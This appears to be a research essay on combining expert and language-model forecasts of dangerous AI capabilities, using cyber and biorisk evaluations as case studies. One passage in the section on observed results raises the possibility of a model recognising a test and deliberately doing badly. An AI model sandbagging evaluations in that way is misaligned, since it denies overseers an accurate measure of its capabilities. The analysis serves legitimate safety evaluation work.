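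By McConway's theorem, a synthesis has the marginalization property if and only if its weights and baseline are constant. The logarithmic pool lacks this property but is externally Bayesian, while a synthesis with fixed outcome-dependent weights has neither property.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that this kind of consistency is not especially desirable. In its example, a man asks two professors he does not know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks each how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question are good evidence of whose answer to the first deserves attention, and a rule that gives the same result whether or not he asks the second question ignores that evidence.

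The argument applies to capability forecasts. An assessor's full distribution for a score shows more about their view of the model than a single crossing probability does, and the decision maker may have good reason to respond to it. In the table, though, the forecast rises by 0.08 only because distrusting a report leaves more weight for the baseline, which gives a fairly high probability of a crossing. That is a weak reason for a developer to change its plans. The decision maker should set the bands before seeing any reports, ask for the full distribution where there is a score, and calculate the probability of a crossing from the combined forecast.

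### The results together

| Failure of the linear pool | Does synthesis repair it? | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot correct a consistent bias | Yes | The decision maker must know the bias or estimate it from past results |
| Cannot leave the assessors' range, for a score | Yes | Needs an intercept, a bias correction or coefficients that do not sum to one |
| Cannot leave the assessors' range, for a crossing | In part | A baseline pulls every forecast towards the same value |
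| Too much spread | In part | The best-scoring regression is still too wide; entering the means as point forecasts removes the excess but discards the reported spreads |
| Too little confidence when two assessors with separate evidence agree | No | Needs a likelihood model for the reports, outside the standard form |
| The same with three or more assessors | In part | A majority rule gives 0.896 instead of 0.985, and does badly when the prior is far from one half |
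| One weight for every score | Yes | Weights must depend on all the named values, and the decision maker must know who can recognise which results |
| Result depends on the order of pooling and updating | No, with fixed weights | Updating the weights restores the forecast, but the new weights may not be a valid synthesis function |
| None: the pool gives consistent answers when outcomes are merged | Synthesis loses this | Only constant weights and a constant baseline keep it |

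## How capability forecasts are pooled today, and how accurate they have been

People who forecast dangerous AI capabilities mostly combine individual forecasts by taking a median or a plain average. No published study appears to have applied Bayesian predictive synthesis to forecasts about AI. Masuda and Irie list applications such as forecasting economic output, inflation and oil prices, and *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) notes that most users of the method combine statistical models rather than human opinions.

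The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### Panels of people

Many structured panels use some form of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give separate estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers as a group and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers.

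Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They typically ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a language model can solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a particular kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The researchers fit a distribution to each expert's answers. A simulation then picks an expert at random, draws values for every step of the attack from that expert's distributions, and calculates the overall risk. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so repeating this many times produces an equally weighted linear pool.

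Murray and colleagues take all the steps from one expert at a time because each expert's estimates for the different steps are correlated. Pooling each step separately and then multiplying would lose that correlation, as in the earlier example of finding and exploiting a flaw. The correlation is a good reason to pool at the end of the calculation, but it does not justify weighting the experts equally.

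The experts' answers also come close to a synthesis function, because they give the probability that an attack step succeeds at each level of benchmark performance. If a second panel forecast the benchmark result, a decision maker could combine the two sets of answers with West and Crosse's formula.

Other studies pool forecasts by taking the median. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and reports the median answer for each percentile. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a series of surveys that began in June 2025, applies the term to anyone who was in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies, or who was highly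 accurate on a public forecasting site.

A median is hardly affected by one extreme forecast, and for a yes-or-no event it is externally Bayesian. But taking the median of each percentile can hide disagreement. Suppose three assessors give 90% ranges of 9–11%, 49–51% and 89–91% for a test score. The medians give a range of 49–51%, as though the panel were almost certain, whereas a linear pool would keep all three ranges. Median probabilities may also not sum to one when there are more than two outcomes. If three assessors give low, middle and high results probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), every median is 0.3 and the total is 0.9.

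For rare events, the median can also be far below the average. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, and a quarter of the panel said 1% or more. The quartiles imply an average of at least 0.33%, and it could be much higher. Each forecaster who said 10% would contribute 0.13 percentage points to the average, but would affect the median no more than someone who said 1%. The paper reports the median without discussing other ways to pool the answers.

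### Panels of language models

Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model could require up to a month of part-time work from human experts with a rare combination of skills. They therefore also prompted a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and took the arithmetic mean of the answers. The simulated experts' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups.

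Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for every role in the Delphi procedure, including the facilitator. To combine estimates, they use the mean for single numbers, the median for skewed distributions, and an equally weighted version of Cooke's established method for sets of percentiles. They say the right choice depends on how people will use the estimate.

To check accuracy, they hid one AI agent's result on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from averaging the other agents' results. But the simulated experts' ranges of plausible values contained the true result only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

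This task is easier than forecasting a threshold crossing, because the panel can usually see results from agents both better and worse than the hidden one. On the CyberGym benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown. A forecaster faces the same situation when a new model may be the first to reach a capability threshold. The test also used only one round of estimates, so it does not show whether the Delphi revisions helped.

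Simulated experts may nonetheless be as good as human experts at some kinds of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median superforecaster on a general forecasting benchmark. But five experts simulated by one model share nearly all their evidence, so a plain average is easier to defend for them than for people with separate evidence.

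### A virology test that AI passed years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems that arise in virology experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030.

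The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then compared the virologists' scores with those of current models, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The comparison with the virologists came after the survey, so the forecasters may have misjudged the human teams' ability as well as the pace of AI.

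A median date is not enough to calculate a logarithmic score, but two other answers roughly show how surprising the result was. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a test in early 2026 showed AI matching the top team. Someone who held both views could give a match by then a probability of at most 0.2, because 0.2 × 1.5% already makes up the full 0.3%. Their logarithmic score for the match would be at least 1.61, compared with 0.69 for someone who had said 50%. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide.

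### A laboratory trial in which AI helped less than expected

A high score on a virology test does not show that AI can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives such help. Its 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The main measure was the proportion of each group who completed three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

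Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them:

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

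Chance cannot plausibly explain the error for the group with AI. If novices with AI had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed in only about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' figure of 16%, this would happen in only about one in 280. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was much closer. If it was right, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed in about 9% of trials.

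It is less clear that the forecasters exaggerated AI's relative benefit. Their overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's estimate was 0.79, but only nine people completed all three tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62) and includes 2.25. In a later analysis that combined evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

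More detailed measures also suggest that AI helped. In the group with AI, 69% successfully grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and a larger share completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, warns that such trials may understate what AI could do in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it well, and 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine.

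The forecasters revised their views after seeing the results. For a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026, their median forecast of the success rate in the group with AI was 7%, and half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows only how closely they agreed. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a new group of 77 would have a result between 6% and 7.5% only about 18% of the time. A decision maker who used the spread of the panel's best guesses as a predictive distribution would therefore be far too confident.

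### Who was more accurate

The trial gives some support for trusting superforecasters more than virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of cases. But the differences they tested were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is an earlier and larger comparison, covering 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and that individual forecasters did not outperform simple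 algorithms. Giving superforecasters much more weight because of one laboratory trial would therefore be premature.

### Why new weights would not have been enough

In both biology studies, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction. Any weighted average of the group medians for novices with AI would be between 16% and 40%, but the result was 5.2%. Experts and generalists both expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did, so no weighted average of their medians could have given the actual date, April 2025. Some individuals did better. Parry and colleagues scored forecasts on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. To benefit from their accuracy, the decision maker would have had to know in advance which individuals to trust.

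Synthesis can in principle produce a forecast outside the panel's range by correcting a known bias. But the first panel, on the virology test, expected too little of AI, while the second, on the laboratory trial, expected too much. A decision maker who had learned from the virology test to adjust every forecast towards faster progress would have raised the second panel's forecast of 27%, moving it further from the result. A correction learned from the laboratory trial would have moved the forecast date for the virology test even later.

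One question was about what a model could do on a test, and the other was about what novices could do with a model's help. METR thinks the trial suggests less risk than most experts had inferred from test results alone, so some forecasters may have assumed that a model with high test scores would also help novices in the laboratory. A decision maker could correct forecasts separately for each kind of question, but each correction would then be based on a single result, which is far too little to estimate weights or biases reliably.

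### Yearly surveys of AI progress

Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have been more accurate. For AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people made forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most of those who answered a question about their background had some experience in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year:

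| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by an average of 40. The median forecast was clearly useful, although its largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most directly concerned with a dangerous capability.

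Some of that error may have come from misjudging companies' behaviour rather than AI's ability. Many respondents who explained their answers thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The panel's forecasts were also too low on some questions and too high on others. A decision maker who learned from Cybench to add 20 points to every forecast would have predicted an impossible 108% on SWE-bench Verified.

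The survey also asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025, under its 2023 framework. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

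The average logarithmic score for the three resolved crossings is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 a forecaster would have received for saying 50% each time. The average squared error is 0.258, compared with 0.25 for the same 50% forecasts. These forecasts don't show the same skill as the benchmark forecasts, but three related questions about one company in one year are very weak evidence.

The forecast for biological and related risks is especially hard to interpret. A model could reach the high level by giving people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so and that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. It cites what appears to be the institute's virology study as similar evidence. But the forecasters in that study underestimated AI's score on a test, not the performance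 of people using AI. Hong and colleagues measured the performance of people using AI directly and found no significant increase in the number who completed the core tasks.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The trial used older models than GPT-5.2, and better assistance may not enable many beginners to finish a difficult procedure in eight weeks. But the same panel can look too cautious on a question settled by a company's classification and too alarmed on one settled by a laboratory trial.

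### Forecasts still waiting for answers

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new survey covering benchmark scores, company revenues, uplift (how much AI improves what people can do) and public opinion. Some individual forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that this forecast seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

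Even so, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Laboratory trials will probably not fill the gap quickly. METR reports that the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it ran.

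## The assumptions behind a synthesis, and where they break

For a synthesis to be accurate as well as coherent, six further assumptions must roughly hold. The assessors must be forecasting the same quantity. Past results must resemble the next one, and some of them must fall in the range of outcomes that matters. The decision maker must be able to estimate how strongly the assessors' errors are correlated. The reports must be honest and must not change the outcome, and somebody must eventually observe that outcome. An equally weighted average doesn't use past results, so it relies on fewer of these assumptions than a fitted synthesis.

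### The same quantity

Two tests of hacking ability can show very different gaps between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks. On Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. A forecast of a small improvement would have been right about Irregular's test and badly wrong about the institute's.

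Assumptions about safeguards matter just as much. The institute switched them off, whereas OpenAI tested attempts to get round them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol, although Astra had greater underlying skill. An assessor who expected Astra to be more dangerous than Sol could therefore have been right about the model without safeguards, while one who expected it to be less dangerous could have been right about the public product.

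Two forecasts of a model's time horizon can refer to very different quantities. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are misleading. Whether or not that is fair, averaging a forecast of one kind of horizon with a forecast of the other would be a mistake.

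Synthesis handles this well because West and Crosse's formula lets an assessor forecast something other than the outcome the decision maker cares about. Suppose that in the event case, Assessor 1's 0.2 refers to a test with basic scaffolding, while Assessor 2's 0.6 refers to one with the best scaffolding available, which is the test the decision maker wants to know about. A model that crosses the threshold with basic scaffolding will also cross it with the best. If the decision maker thinks a model that fails with basic scaffolding has a 0.5 chance of crossing the threshold with the best, Assessor 1's report translates into 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The assessors therefore agree, but the linear pool gives 0.4 because it averages their numbers as if they were forecasts of the same outcome.

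The translation is accurate only if the 0.5 is. With 0.1 instead, Assessor 1's report becomes 0.28, and the assessors really do disagree. The decision maker also has to ask what each assessor assumed. Otherwise a difference in assumptions will look like a bias, and a correction learned from past results will fail once the assessor has a different test in mind.

### Past results that resemble the next one

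Matano and Irie fit their weights as though past outcomes were independent draws from one fixed distribution, and their proof that the estimates converge depends on this. Results on the cyber test Zero Energy show how badly the assumption can fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test. After Sol's failures, GPT-6 Astra beat it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

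Suppose Sol had made ten attempts, and a decision maker assumed that every run by any model had the same unknown chance of success, with all values equally likely beforehand. After ten failures, the decision maker would put the probability of 12 successes in a row at about one in 1.4 million. The mistake is to count runs when the forecast is about models. Twelve runs by GPT-6.2 Astra are strong evidence about that model but weak evidence about its successor. Zero Energy has produced at most three results for forecasting the next model, and two of them come from closely related models. People who knew the test well were surprised too. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

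Gradual measures also change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had described a doubling around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the older rate and ten at the newer one. At the newer rate, the factor of 33 between Naam's two measures equals 18 months of progress.

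Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how hard it is to allow for this. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected progress had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Then a model released only two and a half months after the five-hour one had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

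The usual response is to give older results less weight, as McAlinn and West do by letting the synthesis coefficients drift over time. But if each result loses 30% of its influence whenever a new one arrives, the decision maker never has the equivalent of more than about three and a third results. Adapting faster further reduces the already scarce data available to learn from.

A better reply is to forecast departures from a trend instead of raw levels, since the errors around a trend may stay similar even when the levels change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives some support for this. It reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a synthesis built on the 7-month doubling time would still have needed a way to detect the change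 to 3.6 months. And on a test like Zero Energy, success rates give no trend to follow because they jump from 0% to 100%. The running times are more informative, though none could be recorded for Sol: the median successful attack took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Results above the threshold

Fitting outcome-dependent weights changes the weights above the threshold even if no past result lies there, because of the rescaling.

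Suppose Assessor 1 gives a crossing a probability of 0.05 and Assessor 2 gives it 0.40. Their weights on "no crossing" are equal, at ½ each, so that outcome gets ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.775 before rescaling. The decision maker is unsure whom to trust about crossings and compares two extremes:

| Who has all the weight above the threshold | Crossing, before rescaling | No crossing, before rescaling | Crossing, after rescaling |
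|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 2 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.34 |
| Assessor 1 | 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.06 |

If the next model does not cross, that result had a probability of 0.66 under the first set of weights and 0.94 under the second, so it favours moving the weight to Assessor 1 by a factor of 0.94/0.66, or 1.42. After ten non-crossings in a row, the factor is about 34. A decision maker who started out undecided between the two rows would have lowered their forecast from 0.20 to 0.07.

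If the ten cases were alike, this learning is sound. Ten cases in a row without a crossing would happen only 1.6% of the time if the probability of crossing were 0.34 each time, but 54% of the time if it were 0.06. Assessor 2 has repeatedly forecast 0.40 for crossings that did not happen, and so deserves less trust.

But suppose the models have been improving. The first scored 10%, each later one scored six points more, and the threshold is 70%. The tenth model scores 64%, so all ten are non-crossings, and the eleventh will cross if the pattern holds. Assessor 2's forecasts were too high for the early models but may be right, or even too low, for the next. The synthesis now discounts those forecasts because crossings used to be rare, just as that stops being true. It would also recover slowly, since each crossing favours Assessor 2 by a factor of 5.6 and two crossings would not quite offset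 the ten non-crossings.

The fault would be smaller if Assessor 2 had tracked the improvement by also forecasting 0.05 for the first ten models and 0.40 only for the eleventh. The two rows would then have matched for every model, and the non-crossings would not have shifted the weights.

A strong prior helps by delaying the loss of trust in an assessor, but the delay is temporary. A decision maker who starts out 9 to 1 in favour of trusting Assessor 2 about crossings, perhaps because that assessor has built working exploits, stops favouring Assessor 2 after seven non-crossings instead of one.

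Johnson and West's baseline distribution has a larger effect. Under their limit on contradictory answers, neither assessor can have a weight of more than ½ above the threshold here, and the baseline gets the remaining weight. If the baseline gives a crossing a probability of 0.1, the two forecasts become 0.20 and 0.05, and ten non-crossings favour Assessor 1 by a factor of only 6. With a baseline of 0.5, the forecasts are 0.21 and 0.13 and the factor is about 3. The baseline also sets a minimum for the forecast, but the decision maker has to choose that minimum by judgment, and past results don't help.

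Related outcomes are the best source of new information. In the example of steady improvement, anyone who looked at the scores instead of only the failures would have expected the crossing. Developers rely on something similar in their safety plans when they test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous capability may not require the precursor, and that the two may appear together or too close together for anyone to react.

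The Zero Energy results support both sides. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on an easier network, which was small and weakly defended. Sol also scored 85% on Irregular's individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. So there was a warning, months ahead, that models were getting close. Yet Sol failed completely on Zero Energy despite its high scores on single skills, while Astra, whose scores were slightly higher, succeeded completely. A decision maker could reasonably have used the related results to raise the forecast, but not to predict which model would cross the threshold.

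If two assessors both give a crossing a probability of 0.05, but one expects any crossing to be narrow and the other expects it to be enormous, no number of results below the threshold can show which of them is right. The decision maker's initial belief about which is right will therefore remain in the forecast.

### How far the assessors' errors go together

If every pair of assessors has errors with correlation ρ, averaging k of them is worth no more than averaging

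k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

assessors whose errors are unrelated. With ρ = 0.6, ten assessors are worth about 1.6, and a thousand would not be worth 1.7.

People who forecast dangerous capabilities have many reasons to make similar errors. They read the same system cards and the same METR chart, they may consult the same language models, and they have heard one another's arguments. In both of the biology studies, most forecasters erred in the same direction. The overlap can also grow suddenly. Since 1 December, everyone forecasting the next hacking evaluation has had the same striking result from Zero Energy in mind, so correlations estimated from earlier forecasts are probably too low.

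Past results give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If two assessors have ten resolved forecasts each and their errors show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from −0.05 to 0.89. With fifty each, the interval would narrow to 0.39 to 0.75. This uncertainty matters because, in the earlier regression example, raising the correlation between the two latent values from 0 to 0.6 cut the probability of a crossing from 0.25 to 0.09.

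Before any outcomes are known, the decision maker can learn something about whether assessors share evidence from how often their reports agree. The assessors who start from even odds and report either 0.8 or 0.2 will agree on 68% of questions if their evidence is separate, and on all of them if it is identical. A hundred unresolved questions would easily distinguish these two cases. The decision maker needs outcomes to interpret intermediate rates of agreement. Two assessors who agree 85% of the time may share some of their sources, or they may have separate sources and each be right 92% of the time, which would make their reports of 0.8 too cautious.

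A sensible stopgap is to put a prior on how much the assessors' evidence overlaps. Suppose the decision maker thinks the evidence is equally likely to be separate or identical, and both assessors say 0.8. That pair of reports has a probability of 0.34 if the evidence is separate and 0.5 if it is identical, so their agreement makes a common source more likely. The combined forecast is 0.86, compared with 0.94 if the evidence were known to be separate and 0.80 if it were known to be identical.

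It would be better to ask the assessors what they have seen, but they may not be free to answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a disclosure helps a decision maker, who learns that METR's view rests partly on evidence that Anthropic's researchers also have but outside assessors lack, though the decision maker must still guess how much weight that evidence deserves.

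### Honest reports that leave the outcome alone

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the score is all that the assessor cares about. Suppose an assessor who works for the developer believes that the probability of a crossing is p and reports q. The decision maker scores the report by its squared gap from the outcome, but a higher report also means delays, which cost the assessor b for each unit of q. The expected total cost is

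p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² + bq,

which is lowest at q = p − b/2. With b = 0.4, someone who believes 0.6 reports 0.4.

A synthesis can undo this kind of shading if the shading is steady, because the decision maker can learn that the reports run 0.2 too low and add the difference back. Shading does more damage when a threshold causes it. Suppose a report of 0.5 or more triggers a delay, and the assessor loses the equivalent of 0.04 in score from the delay. Shading a report from p down to 0.5 lowers the expected score by (p − 0.5)², which is less than 0.04 whenever p is below 0.7. Everyone with a belief from 0.5 up to 0.7 therefore reports just under 0.5. No correction can then distinguish a belief of 0.52 from one of 0.69, because both lead to the same report.

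An assessor's stake in the answer may push its reports up as well as down. OpenAI itself classified Astra as Critical, although the rating brought extra obligations, and a company may want the world to know how capable its model is. Outside assessors may also have interests, such as a reputation for having warned early. The most practical remedy is to include people whose pay and standing do not depend on the answer and, where possible, not to tell them the exact forecast probability at which the developer starts preparing. Developers publish their capability thresholds, but they need not publish that probability.

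Honest forecasts can still go wrong by changing what they predict. Suppose a developer responds to any forecast of 0.5 or more from the decision maker by removing hacking material from the next model's training data, which lowers the probability of a crossing from 0.6 to 0.2. No forecast can then be correct, because a forecast of 0.5 or more makes the probability 0.2 and a lower one leaves it at 0.6. A correct forecast can exist if the developer's response is more gradual. If the probability that the developer acts equals the forecast q, the crossing probability is 0.6 − 0.4q, and a forecast of about 0.43 is correct.

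Asking for two conditional forecasts solves the logical problem. The assessors say how likely a crossing is if the developer acts and how likely it is if the developer does not, and the decision maker uses the second forecast to decide whether to act. But this makes it hard to correct the synthesis using the results, because each time the developer acts, the forecast for inaction can't be checked. If that forecast is 0.6 and the developer acts, only about one in five of these models will cross. A careless decision maker who compares the two figures will conclude that the assessors are alarmists and correct 0.6 to 0.2. The developer will then stop acting, and the true probability of a crossing will go back up to 0.6.

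Capability forecasts are less exposed to this problem than forecasts of actual harm. Most responses to a warning, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts or protecting the weights from theft, don't change the model's underlying capability. For example, OpenAI's stronger safeguards could not have changed the results on Zero Energy. The decision maker can therefore avoid much of the problem by defining the outcome as a result without safeguards. The problem remains if the developer changes the training or halts development, since a halt may leave no finished model to test.

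### A result that somebody observes

Learning from past forecasts requires knowing whether they came true. A model that passes a test has shown the capability, but one that fails may still have it, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators got the best out of the model. They also warn that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Fine-tuning may force it to show skills that people can demonstrate, but there are no training examples for a kind of flaw that nobody has discovered.

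Suppose the tests detect only half of real crossings. If 40% of models cross, the record will show 20%, and an assessor who correctly says 0.4 will seem to have forecast twice the true rate. In the example with forecasts of 0.34 and 0.06, each recorded non-crossing should then favour Assessor 1 by a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.42, and ten of them by about 5 instead of 34. This correction is easy to calculate if the decision maker knows the detection rate, but finding that rate requires a later and better test of the same model. Evaluators seldom have reason to run one once a newer model is out. The rate may also fall as models become better at recognising tests.

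The threshold can also be vague. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, and people can disagree about how many that is and how hardened they must be. Irregular's results for Astra were evidence against OpenAI's verdict, while the institute considers its own results to support it. A decision maker who had treated Irregular's report as final would have recorded that Astra had not crossed the threshold and moved weight to the wrong assessors.

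A synthesis can use an uncertain outcome without treating it as certain. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability. Suppose the decision maker thought this statement four times as likely if Astra had crossed the threshold as if it had not. With the same two sets of weights, the statement would favour Assessor 2 by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.6 for a confirmed crossing. This is a reasonable approach in the weeks before a verdict, and it also works if the result is permanently disputed.

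Scores also contain errors. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that shifts the date on which a model reaches a given horizon by more than four months either way. How accurate Cotra's forecast looks also depends on the tasks. Its median of 24 hours soon looked too low, but in November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

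A decision maker who has some idea of the size of errors of this kind can allow for them by widening the forecast or giving more weight to a spread-out baseline. Neither adjustment helps with a danger that nobody thought to test for. The baseline covers only the outcomes on the decision maker's list, so a capability missing from the list gets no probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models work well for nuclear plants and aircraft because engineers can list the ways these systems fail, and that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI.

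## Making a decision when few forecasts have been resolved

A decision maker usually has to act long before it has enough data to check these assumptions. Suppose two assessors have each forecast whether twelve earlier models would cross a capability threshold, and none did. A developer has nearly finished another model. Safeguards for it would cost 1 unit, and a crossing without safeguards would cost 10. If the safeguards would prevent all of the harm, the developer should pay for them whenever the probability of a crossing is above 0.1. If they would prevent only half of it, the probability has to be above 0.2.

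In the event case, the assessors report 0.2 and 0.6. Any rule that stays within that range gives a probability above 0.1, so the developer should act and doesn't need to choose between rules. The choice matters when the reports fall on either side of the cut-off. If the assessors report 0.02 and 0.30, the decision depends on how the decision maker combines them:

| Rule | Probability of a crossing | Safeguards? |
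|---|---|---|
| Equal linear pool | 0.16 | Yes |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.086 | No |
| Synthesis that treats either alarm as sufficient | 0.31 | Yes |
| Separate evidence, shared prior of 0.05 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Separate evidence, shared prior of 0.10 | 0.07 | No |
| Linear pool, weights updated on the twelve results | 0.025 | No |

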